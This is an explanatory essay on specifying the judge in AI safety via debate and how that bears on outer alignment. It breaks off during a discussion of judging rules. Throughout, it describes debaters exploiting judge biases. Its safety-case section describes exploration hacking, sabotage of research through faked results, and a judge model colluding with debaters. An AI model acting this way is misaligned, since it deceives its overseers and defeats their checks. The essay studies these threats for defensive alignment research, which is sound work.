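# Specifying the judge in AI safety via debate, and its link to outer alignment

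## How a debate is run and why its judge stands in for the objective

AI safety via debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check directly. During training, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question in front of a judge, either a person or another AI model, and the system that the judge picks receives the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*.

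People can show a system how to do some tasks, such as labelling images. They cannot perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly jointed robot, but they can recognise success when they see it. There are also tasks where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply. A debate continues this exchange until a person can decide.

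The judge's verdict takes the place of a description, written in advance, of what a correct answer looks like, so whoever specifies the judge specifies what the debaters learn to do. How well anyone can specify a judge therefore determines whether debate solves the problem of stating what developers want from an AI system or moves that problem into the judge.

### The game

A debate, in its simplest version, has five parts:

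1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The last rule makes the game zero-sum. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the judge picks Alice with probability *p*, then Alice's expected payoff is 2*p* − 1 and Bob's is 1 − 2*p*. Training works by self-play, much as AlphaZero learned Go. Copies of one network debate each other, and as one copy improves, it becomes harder for the other to beat. After training, users need only the opening answer and don't have to run the debate, because a system that has learned which answers survive attack should open with one that does.

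Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had not thought of, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

The judge could have felt certain of one answer after Bob's opening and of the other after the passport objection. So the debate ends when a debater resigns because they have no statement left that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

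The exchange also omits nearly everything a travel guide would contain, as Irving and colleagues intended. Alice may not switch to Hawaii, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and switching would concede the game. The complete case for Bali is a tree of every point and counterpoint, far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single branch. That branch is informative only if the debaters are good. A strong Alice would have used her best objection to Bali, so the failure of the passport objection is evidence that the objections she didn't raise would fail too.

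Debate depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that training leads to an honest equilibrium, in which neither debater gains by departing from honest argument.

### One sentence of instructions

A human judge needs instructions in ordinary language for deciding who won. The sample instruction in the 2018 paper is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

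The instruction is hard to apply because it leaves unclear to whom and for what a statement must be useful. In the holiday example the judge and the traveller are the same person, but a judge of advice on a hospital budget has to decide whose interests count. The purpose matters too. Suppose that Alice, while defending Alaska, mentions a prescription that the traveller would need for Bali and would have forgotten. This may be the most useful true statement in the debate, even if Bali is the better holiday. In that case, a judge who followed the instruction literally would declare Alice the winner although she defended the worse answer.

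"True" is harder still, because the judge can only form an opinion about what is true by reading the transcript, and the training process has no other measure of truth. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on human judges, says that the debaters are "not motivated by truth separate from the human's judgments". It suggests reflective equilibrium as a better standard, meaning the answer a person would give with unlimited time to think, all the relevant knowledge, and every bias pointed out. But it also concedes that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for actual humans, and that people would probably still disagree after reaching it.

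Irving and colleagues did not think one sentence was enough to instruct the judge. They want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission, and to punish misleading statements once the opponent has exposed them. They also want the judge to accept that refuting one point in the opponent's case is enough. They warn that practical training can at best get close to equilibrium, and that near equilibrium the debaters' behaviour depends critically on the judge and the instructions. Training with a judge who values better arguments will therefore produce different debaters than training with one who values exposing flaws.

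### What the debaters are trained on

The debaters' reward depends only on the judge's verdict, not directly on truth or usefulness. The one machine experiment in the 2018 paper shows a consequence of this on a small scale.

The debaters saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters revealed in turn. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each had to declare its digit at the start. The debaters were a search program with full access to the judge, a substitute for perfectly trained ones. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With the debaters choosing the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. (The figures are not quite like for like. Alone, the classifier chose among ten digits, and in the debate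 between two, although the liar took the image if any of the nine possible lies worked.)

Debate helped this judge a good deal, but some lies still succeeded. These clustered on 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9, whereas the classifier's mistakes on random pixels were spread more or less across all the digits. Irving and colleagues suspect this is an artefact of their rules, which let debaters reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater therefore could not show the black spot that proves a digit is not an 8. The liar found this weakness just by searching for winning verdicts, without being programmed to exploit it.

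### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced two terms that help separate what the judge is responsible for from what it is not.

Outer alignment means that fully optimising the training objective would produce the behaviour its designers intend. If a news feed is meant to show people what they would choose on reflection, training it on clicks and likes fails this test, because the feed could maximise both and still show people something else.

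Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the red objects. In that case, the reward was correct, but the agent learned a different goal that also fit its training data.

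Debate is mainly a proposal about outer alignment. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced the paper, describes the method as a way to get a training signal for complex goals, not as a guarantee that a system will hold to those goals in new conditions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains that the first debater can defend any position, so in the limit of training it will defend the one most likely to win. Outer alignment therefore requires that honest, cooperative, helpful advice wins. The overview calls this "a very open question" and notes that it could fail because complex arguments may be harder to defend, whether or not they are true.

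### Three gaps between the intention and the verdict

Developers write a judging rule to express what they want, and a person applies it to produce verdicts. Because human time is expensive, a judge model learns to predict those verdicts and supplies most of the rewards that shape the debater's behaviour in training. Specifying the judge means making the rule match the developers' intention, the person's verdicts match the rule, and the model's predictions match the verdicts.

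The judge's rule may fail to capture the intention behind it. A judge could apply "most useful true thing" perfectly and still reward Alice for the remark about the prescription, and a more careful judge would do so more reliably. One way to reduce this problem is to avoid the questions where it is worst. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research agent is safe, and it limits the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding value judgements. That makes the rule easier to write, but it leaves out the questions on which people most need to state what they want.

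The judge may fail to apply the rule correctly. People tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. They also misunderstand things. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recounts an informal trial in which two debaters argued a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who decided that the liar was the honest one. The layperson had misread the question, which a better rule would not have prevented, and the honest debater never corrected the mistake because he or she didn't know what the judge was thinking. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues more generally that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

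A model that stands in for a human judge may not judge debates as the human would. Irving and colleagues argued that a judge model need not be as capable as the debaters, since judging ought to be easier than debating. They also noted that this gap can be measured by showing the same debate to the model and to a person. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, so the gap is the easiest of them to monitor. Recent evidence suggests that it is worth monitoring. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed, brought no such gain. With several judges and weighted votes, human accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of language models, though this does not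 rule out a gain. A model that responds to arguments differently from people gives the debaters a different objective, even if it applies the same rule.

Buhl and colleagues ask for separate evidence that the human judgements have bounded systematic error with respect to reality, and that the simulated judge has bounded systematic error with respect to the humans. Random errors should average out over the course of training, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic errors, which recur in a predictable direction. Suppose, for illustration, that on some fixed set of debates the human departs from the rule in 5% of cases and the simulated judge departs from the human in another 5%. The simulated judge then departs from the rule in at most 10%. But training changes which debates occur, because it moves the debaters towards whatever wins, including cases within that 10%.

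Even with perfect verdicts, rewards might not produce the intended behaviour, because inner alignment can fail and training may never reach the equilibrium. The post version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists what debate needs before it solves outer alignment: evidence that the debaters have not held back from strategies that would earn more reward; a remedy for obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know to be flawed although neither can find the flaw; and good human input. On this account, debate solves outer alignment only if somebody supplies a good judge, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

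### How a limited judge could settle hard questions

The theoretical case that a slow, forgetful human can judge debaters far more capable than any human rests on an analogy with complexity theory. This branch of computer science sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them.

Replace the human with a fast program *H*, where "fast" means that its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. Now let one AI system propose a solution *x* for *H* to check. This reaches the class NP, whose problems may be very hard to solve but have solutions that are quick to verify, like a completed sudoku. Next add an opponent. Alice wins if there is some *x* such that, for every reply *y* from Bob, *H* sides with Alice:

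∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, but no faster than a fixed power of it, debate under perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it runs. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

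Go illustrates the idea. A novice cannot tell whether Black or White should win from a given position. But if two perfect players play it out, the novice can find the winner by checking that the moves are legal and counting the score, after seeing only one of an astronomical number of possible games. Debaters can similarly narrow a dispute about an enormous sum by repeatedly halving the part in dispute, until the judge has only a single term to check.

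The theorem assumes a suitable judge. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, "we can choose" a fast judge *H* such that optimal play solves it. Someone has to pick the *H* that fits the problem, and *H* must then run without mistakes, since the theory's judges are "limited but free of error". The theorem therefore applies only once the rule matches the intention and the judge follows the rule. Both conditions hold automatically in Go, because the rules of the game define winning, but no such rules define a good holiday.

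Later theoretical work has reduced the computation required of the debaters and the time required of the judge. The 2018 result let the honest debater simulate an exponential number of computing steps, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation built from *s* elementary logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns yes or no to any question, and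 looks for protocols that consult it only a few times. But when the judge is a person and the verdict depends on a single check, one mistake in that check can reverse the verdict.

Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE argument that above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the debaters limits debate. They leave the question of whether people are above it to experiment. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* speculates that below the threshold, debate would amplify a weak judge's biases, and the best debaters would be the ones that had learned to exploit them. The essay acknowledges that the threshold is only an intuition and may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

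## What must hold for a judged debate to reward the intended behaviour

The PSPACE theorem assumes a suitable judge. Anyone providing a real judge needs conditions against which to check a proposed judging rule, preferably before training debaters on it.

The rule itself must meet three conditions. First, honest argument must be the best strategy under the rule once both debaters are fully trained, at least for the kind of question they will debate. Second, while both debaters still argue badly, the rule must reward whatever moves them towards honest argument, or training may never get there. Third, a person, perhaps with some coaching, must be able to follow the rule both early in training, when many of the statements in a debate are wrong, and late in training, when few are.

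The rule "Vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be true" is about the easiest to follow, but it has trouble meeting the other two conditions. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debate is about the total of 3, 8, 5, 6, 2, 7, 4 and 5. Alice says 40, which is right, and Bob says 43. Skilled debaters can settle this quickly. Bob has to split his 43 between the two halves of the list, and he says 22 and 21. Alice disputes the 21, Bob splits it into 9 and 12, Alice disputes the 12, and the judge adds 4 and 5 and gets 9, not 12.

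Now suppose that neither debater has learned to add. Alice may still catch a mistake in Bob's working, but her own working is usually just as bad, so the judge has little reason to believe her answer of 40. A judge who votes for the likelier answer will often ignore the mistake, so Alice gets no reward for exposing it. Splitting totals into parts doesn't help the debaters either, because the judge has no reason to believe the parts.

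A different problem arises late in training. If the debaters choose their answers in turn, the first debater will nearly always take the right answer and leave a wrong one for the opponent. A judge who has noticed this will believe the first debater and discount objections, so the first debater could start lying and still win. Honest argument is then no longer an equilibrium, even though the judge is sincerely following the rule. If the two sides of a yes/no question are assigned at random, the judge can no longer use the order of answers to guess who is right. Random assignment doesn't help debaters early in training, though training them on human debates first might.

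### Honest advice has to be the likeliest winner

A judge can pick the true answer in most debates and still fail Evan Hubinger's condition in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, that honest, helpful advice must be the likeliest to win. Suppose a question has one true answer and twenty false ones, and the true answer beats nineteen of the false ones but the twentieth beats every other answer. If researchers tested the judge on debates between the true answer and a randomly chosen false one, the judge would be right 95% of the time. A fully trained debater would still defend the twentieth false answer every time.

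An honest debater could lose if the truth needs a complicated argument, which gives an opponent more to attack. Hubinger thinks cross-examination might help by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the exchange while the judge watches. In his analysis, whether honesty wins also depends on the questions, the judge and the length of the debate, so a judge who rewards honesty in one setting may not do so in another.

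### A model in which the judge makes no mistakes

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out a case of this kind mathematically. In their model, a long list of features describes the world, and the true answer to a question is a number *f* between 0 and 1 that depends on some of those features. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers simultaneously and then take turns revealing features, one each per round. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them perfectly, but has the patience for only *N* rounds. If the judge ends up believing *b*, and Alice and Bob answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, Alice's payoff is

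|*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|

and Bob's is the negative of that. Each debater therefore wants to be closer to the judge's final belief than the other. The debaters can't lie about features, because the model assumes that an opponent would point out the lie and the judge would check it and punish the liar.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if it has passed three tests, and the judge thinks it had an even chance of passing each one. The judge's starting belief that the bridge is safe is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. In fact the bridge passed all three. Alice answers "safe" (1) and Bob answers "unsafe" (0). Each round, Alice reveals one passed test, which doubles the judge's belief. Bob has no evidence for his side, so he talks about the colour of the paint, which is irrelevant to safety.

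| Rounds | Judge's final belief that the bridge is safe | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the debate has only one round, Alice loses even though she is right, Bob has said nothing relevant, and the judge has reasoned perfectly. If the debaters may answer with any number between 0 and 1, both will learn to answer 1/4, because that is what the judge will believe.

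Kovařík and Carey prove that *N* rounds are enough when the answer depends on at most *N* features, since either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature than there are rounds, the error can be as large as 1, and for some questions it averages 1/2.

The outcome of the bridge example depends heavily on what the debaters are allowed to say. Alice can report a single test, but she can't claim that the bridge passed all three and challenge Bob to name one it failed. If she could, the judge could settle the debate by checking the test Bob named. Recursive debate also relies on narrowing the dispute to a single subclaim that the judge can check. Changing the rules of argument can therefore lead the same judge to reward the right side instead of the wrong one.

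Debates in the model can also fail in ways that resemble ordinary arguments. Bob can raise an improbable problem that has an equally improbable fix. The judge's belief in Alice's answer drops until she spends a round revealing the fix, and Bob can repeat this until the judge runs out of patience. On other questions, every new feature reverses the answer, so a judge can be confident after each statement and change sides after the next.

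Under this model, developers can also check for error by running a debate in both speaking orders and comparing the outcomes. If the order changes the judge's final belief by δ, the error can be δ/2 or more, even with perfect play. A large difference is therefore a warning sign, but the error can also be large when the difference is small. In the bridge example, the order makes no difference, and the error after one round is still 3/4.

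Debate works better when each argument is independent evidence, as with the pros and cons of buying a car. The evidence then adds up (in log odds), each side presents its strongest points first, and the only error comes from arguments the debaters had no time to make, though this can still decide the outcome. If the honest debater has ten points of strength 1 and the dishonest one has two of strength 3, the dishonest debater leads 6 to 2 after two rounds, and the honest one doesn't get ahead until the seventh.

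All of these failures occur even when the judge starts with the right probabilities and never makes a mistake. Kovařík and Carey warn that problems they found in the worst cases might become normal with a biased judge.

### The safety case, claim by claim

Buhl and colleagues fit conditions of this kind into a single argument for deploying a system. Their sketch, from May 2025, concerns an AI research agent in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question and leave it to work for perhaps 12 hours, on something that would take people one to two weeks. It sends back the equivalent of a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

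1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by arguing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. During deployment, the error rate doesn't drift above a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

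Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main threat to the first claim, though they describe this ranking of threats as mostly a hunch. A system might avoid trying certain strategies, such as good counterarguments it aims to hide from people, because training would reinforce them if they won. Developers therefore need exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up substantial rewards. The sketch offers ideas for obtaining them but no established method. One idea is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob against her, and see whether her reward falls. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. A commenter on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) post about the sketch objected that a complete solution would let people extract any knowledge from an AI system that they could verify, and that this may be nearly as hard as alignment itself.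 The value of exploration also depends on the judge's accuracy, since debaters that explore thoroughly will find a bad judge's weaknesses too.

The judge first appears in the argument's second claim. Developers use debate because they can't check most of the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure, *M*, that is too large to run. It writes out every argument and counterargument and asks a human judge, or a simulation of one, to decide at the end of every branch. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and that the answers from *M* are mostly true, even after slight disturbances.

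Obfuscated arguments threaten the match between debate and *M*, because writing out the whole tree would expose a flaw that the debaters can't find. *M* itself could also be wrong. Some knowledge comes from experience with many examples and doesn't reduce to a chain of steps, and Buhl and colleagues suspect that research taste may be like this. A true claim that rests on such knowledge could lose. If a debater used the same word in different senses in different branches, a false claim could win, because a judge who saw only the end of each branch would find nothing wrong. And if tiny changes in the probabilities along the way can change the answer to a question, approximating *M* is not good enough. The sketch's protocol gives no answer to such questions, which is safe but not very useful.

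To support the third claim, the developer keeps using debates to evaluate every answer and action while the system is deployed, and regularly trains the system on the results. The fourth claim depends partly on how many bad actions the agent takes between resets. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 1,000 actions between resets and 1% of them are bad. That makes ten bad actions on average, so successful sabotage would have to require comfortably more than ten. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that these errors are coordinated and as harmful as possible.

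A bad judge would undermine other parts of the argument besides the second claim. Training during deployment uses the same reward as the original training, so it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently. The sketch adds a final check, in which a separately trained version of the model debates the finished paper several times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate catches occasional lapses, but if the judge consistently misses some kind of flaw, every debate may miss it too.

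In UK AISI's summary, solving outer alignment requires adding exploration guarantees to debate, which support the first claim, as well as good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which support the second. In the same summary, continued training then solves inner alignment well enough for settings where a few mistakes do little damage. This uses "outer alignment" a little broadly, since exploration guarantees are evidence about whether training fully optimises the objective, not about whether the objective is good. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument along these lines.

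### What "good human input" has to mean

UK AISI defines good human input as judgements that "sufficiently reliably reward correct answers" across the relevant range of questions that people judge.

People judge the small questions at the ends of a debate's branches. A judge has to know whether a particular step in a 30-page machine learning paper is right, not whether the whole paper is. This is much easier, which is the main reason to hope that a person can do it.

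The judge must be reliable on whatever subclaims trained debaters bring to it, so a good record on subclaims that researchers picked is not enough. A developer needs to test the judge in debates between strong debaters, and test it again when the debaters improve.

No numerical threshold defines "sufficiently", which Buhl and colleagues list among the open difficulties. Even with a good estimate of systematic error, a developer would still have to work out how much error is acceptable. The estimate is also hard to get. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but success there may not carry over to less clear-cut subjects. In those subjects, they can look for biases that psychologists have already described, but this leaves undiscovered biases unaccounted for.

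If a model simulates the human judge, it must also provide good input. Buhl and colleagues worry most here that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent what people would have decided, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They suggest testing whether the model is capable of such scheming, but admit that the test may not rule this out for a judge model capable enough to be useful.

### Does debate assume an aligned judge?

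Critics object that debate depends on what it is supposed to produce, because someone in the game must already want the truth. If developers knew how to build an AI system that wanted the truth, they could ask it questions directly, without a debate.

Defenders of debate reasonably argue that the debaters only have to want to win, because the game is supposed to make honesty the way to win. The theorems about debate assume that the debaters are capable, but not that they have good goals. Truth-seeking debaters would even fit the game poorly, because, as *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* points out, the second debater has to argue for an answer it believes to be worse. Defenders concede that the theorems often prove only that honesty is always a winning strategy, which doesn't rule out other winning strategies, and that practical training may not find the equilibrium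 the theorems describe.

Defenders of debate do accept that the judge must aim at the truth. They don't find this troubling, and most critics would agree if the judge is human. People may err, but developers can instruct and pay them to try to judge truthfully.

The dispute is about AI judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compares debate with courts and considers the alternative of a neutral magistrate who investigates the case instead of hearing two opposed sides. It favours debate because an AI magistrate would need a direct incentive to seek the truth, "which is precisely the problem we are trying to solve in the first place". This objection seems to apply equally to an AI system that judges debates.

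One proposed solution is bootstrapping, in which developers use the previous, already aligned generation of AI to judge the next. Critics reply that no existing model is fully aligned, and that each generation would be at most as well aligned as the one before, and probably less. Defenders think alignment could either improve or decline from one generation to the next. It could improve because a more capable model may be better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, and developers could then train its successor on them.

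The critics are right that debate still places a requirement on the judge model, but the requirement is weaker. The model has to give the verdict that a careful person would give on a narrow question, and developers can check a sample of its verdicts against those of real people. It doesn't need to pursue truth in general or have good goals outside the debate. This is much less than developers would need from a system they could trust with the original question. How much less depends on how narrow the final questions are, and on whether the judge model behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

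Human courts are only partial evidence about whether debate works. Some complaints about adversarial trials don't apply to AI debate, because developers can have the same model argue both sides, so neither side has a better lawyer. But *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* leaves open whether weighing two opposing accounts of the facts leads to the truth in the limit, and notes that critics of the courts accuse judges, too, of motivated reasoning.

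### Questions on which people have no reliable judgement

A sincere judge can still have no basis for a decision. In a comment on the UK AISI post, Wei Dai, who has written about how people make progress in philosophy, worried that debate would present human judges with kinds of questions they had never considered and did not know how to think about. They might either answer in confusion or need a great deal of time. Dai argued that people generally seem to deal with unfamiliar questions through philosophy, which is very slow.

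Irving, a co-author of the sketch, broadly agreed. He hoped to assume only that people are usually right about familiar kinds of question, and to design protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from them. He also suggested that people could formalise parts of a subject, check the formal version while the questions are still familiar, and rely on it afterwards. But he conceded that the protocol wouldn't be competitive if all the important questions were unfamiliar.

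Dai doubted that formalising would help. In decision theory, for instance, proposed formal solutions have looked good at first but turned out to be flawed, and nobody can say exactly where they hold. Irving compared them to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works over a wide range. People began to see its limits long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Debaters might not be able to make people understand a better theory, but they could still argue that a question falls outside the range in which people have tested the existing theory. The right verdict would then be that there is no answer. Irving called this a cap on capability. The cap is tolerable only if people can manage without the missing answers, and they might not be able to if several AI systems are competing. Irving said he was not confident in this picture.

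Dai also worried that people accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He thought that people left to themselves probably make progress over time, but that this process is fragile and would break down under much optimisation pressure. Debate training applies this pressure because it searches for whatever persuades the judge.

Another participant thought the discussion was confusing questions whose true answer is hard to find, which occur in both technical subjects and philosophy, with questions that have no true answer, where people have to deliberate about what they want. The participant put ethics and decision theory in the second group, and considered this deliberation very important but a separate problem from getting debate to work.

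If value judgements have no true answers, "systematic error with respect to reality" has no meaning for them, and no experiment could measure the judge's error rate on them. The only consistent choice is then to leave them out, as Buhl and colleagues do. But somebody has to notice them first. A debate about which of two experiments to run first can easily come down to which result would matter more, and the judge is then making a value judgement inside a technical question.

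### Would truthful answers be enough?

Even if all these conditions hold and debate reliably produces true answers, that may not solve alignment. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024), who has run debate experiments with both people and AI systems, rejects the argument that it would because users could simply ask the system what the right thing to do is. He thinks it is defensible to claim that good oversight leads to whatever conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. But he sees no reason to extend that claim to questions about what someone ought to do, because nobody knows how to produce the training signal.

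One difficulty is that a judge usually sees what a user asked for but not what the user wanted. Michael calls this the specification gap. If a traveller asks for the warmest destination within budget, a debate can establish that it is Bali. But the debaters never discuss whether the traveller would have preferred somewhere cooler and quieter, so even a flawless judge would reward the answer.

The traveller could judge the debate in person, but the debaters would then have to know what the traveller values to know which arguments are relevant. Travellers value different things, so one debater can't serve them all. Training would also need a judge model. For factual questions, Michael thinks developers can agree on common standards of evidence and train a model to apply them. For preferences, they would have to model a whole population of users, and the people who eventually use the system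 may differ from that population.

Michael considers another gap, which he calls the idealization gap, more serious. People are often wrong about what they want, and someone may have manipulated their desires. Ideally, a wiser version of the user would give the verdict, but no such person exists. Reflective equilibrium is hard to use as a standard for the same reason. Michael says that nobody has any idea how to bridge this gap.

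Michael proposes an experiment in which a user writes down a naive idea of what they want as a specification, and an AI system then helps them reflect and revise it. The test is whether the user, looking back, considers the new version better. Michael acknowledges that a manipulated user might also say it is. He answers that if people can ever be right when they say this, researchers can try to work out under what conditions, and restrict the process to those conditions.

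Buhl and colleagues also list the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem, so they disagree less with this view than the slogan about solving outer alignment might suggest. Their argument requires an agent with limited means of doing harm to give true answers to technical questions. For that purpose, debate replaces a hard specification question with many easier ones about particular steps, but it does not do this for the question of what users want. Even on technical questions, a debater can choose which true things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that it could use this freedom to pursue unwanted ends while the judge still reaches the correct verdict.

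## Writing the rule by which the judge decides, and the payoffs

Even when a question has a clear right answer, whoever writes the judging rule has to decide how the judge should treat claims they can't check. Adding up a list of numbers isolates this difficulty, because nobody disagrees about what counts as the right answer.

Take the list 12, 9, 17, 12, 8, 13, 6, 14. The first four numbers add up to 50 and the last four to 41, so the total is 91. As in the earlier sum, the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and has patience for only a few such additions. Alice honestly says 91, and Bob says 92. (A real judge could work through all seven additions, but the short list stands in for one with a million entries.)

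In a recursive debate, Bob again has to split each total in two, and Alice challenges one of the parts.

| Split | Bob's claim | True values | Alice challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 is 50 + 42 | 50 and 41 | 42 |
| 2 | 42 is 21 + 21 | 21 and 20 | the second 21 |
| 3 | 21 is 6 + 14 | 6 + 14 is 20 | the sum itself |

The judge adds 6 and 14, gets 20, and Bob loses. He could have put the extra 1 somewhere else, for instance by claiming 51 for the first half, but he couldn't have removed it, because if both parts were right and added up to his total, the total would be right too. Every split therefore leaves Alice a false part to challenge. Each split also halves the list in dispute, so eight numbers take three splits and a million take twenty.

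All this works only if the judging rule gives Bob a reason to split his totals and makes the judge decide the whole debate on one small sum.

### Voting for the likelier answer

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Abram Demski tried several rules on a sum of this kind. Under the simplest, the judge votes for the answer they think is more likely. Demski considered this the ideal rule if it worked, since the judge only has to give an honest opinion, but he concluded that it fails whether or not the judge trusts the debaters.

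A distrustful judge doesn't accept a total without checking it. After the third split, this judge knows that Bob was wrong about 6 + 14. But nobody has checked the other figures, and Bob might have made a second mistake that cancels out the first, so the judge still has no good evidence that the total is 91. Debaters therefore gain little from splitting, even if they have mastered it.

A distrustful judge who has to pick someone may still lean slightly towards Alice, because the mistake makes 92 somewhat less likely. That would give her some reward for finding the mistake, but a rough guess that the total is "about 95" could outweigh this lean.

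A trusting judge favours the first speaker, so if Bob spoke first, the judge may dismiss even a proven mistake as a slip that doesn't affect the total. Demski left open whether a moderately trusting judge would do better, but said he would want to see an argument for that.

Market making, a related proposal, has a similar limitation. The judge gives an honest probability, and an AI system is rewarded for finding arguments that shift a forecast of that probability. If the question were the sum of a list of numbers, the judge would have no reason to believe an unsupported claim about the sum of half the list, so the arguments would have to include every addition. A list of a million numbers would need 999,999 additions instead of twenty splits. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) develops a scheme of the market-making type for systems made of several language models.

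Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended honest opinion in a reply to Demski. She thought other data could make up for the weak rewards early in training. Besides starting from human debates, a system could learn to predict people's behaviour in general, including the judge's verdicts.

Kosoy also rejected an assumption behind Demski's objection, arguing that debate could be useful even if it handled only answers whose full justification a person can follow, because an AI system might find those answers far faster than all of humanity could. If Alice had room to show all seven additions, she could convince even a distrustful judge that the total is 91. Demski felt much better about this version, but Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, said he mostly cared about the more ambitious version, in which the complete argument is too large for anyone to read. Honest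 opinion may therefore be an adequate rule for the modest version, but the ambitious one needs some rule about when to believe claims that nobody has checked.

### Letting unanswered claims stand

One such rule comes from school debating competitions. The judge treats a statement as right if nobody opposes it and as wrong if somebody refutes it, unless somebody refutes the refutation, and so on.

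This gives Alice a reason to attack Bob's figures, because any figure she ignores will count as true. But suppose Bob has the last turn. Alice has said that the second half of the list adds up to 41, and Bob replies that she left something out and that it adds up to 42. She has no turn left to answer, so his refutation stands and he wins with 92. If the debate had lasted one turn longer, she would have won. Demski called this a terrible rule because it rewards whoever speaks last, and didn't examine it further.

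The problem also affects earlier turns. A debater who knows when the debate will end can make an indefensible statement on the last turn, or use the second-to-last turn to make a statement that would take more than one turn to expose. Demski suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every turn. Every claim would then face the same expected amount of further debate, and no debater would know that a claim was safe from rebuttal. Christiano confirmed that debaters did know the length of the debate under OpenAI's rules.

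### The first falsehood loses

Demski took another rule from the holiday example in the original paper, where Irving and colleagues say that Alice loses if she abandons Alaska for Hawaii. Under this rule, the first debater to say something false loses. A statement counts as false if the judge thinks it is wrong, perhaps after hearing the opponent's arguments. If the judge finds no false statements, they vote for the more likely answer.

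Demski liked this rule at first because it seemed likely to train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer. But he then wrote an imaginary debate in which the liar wins.

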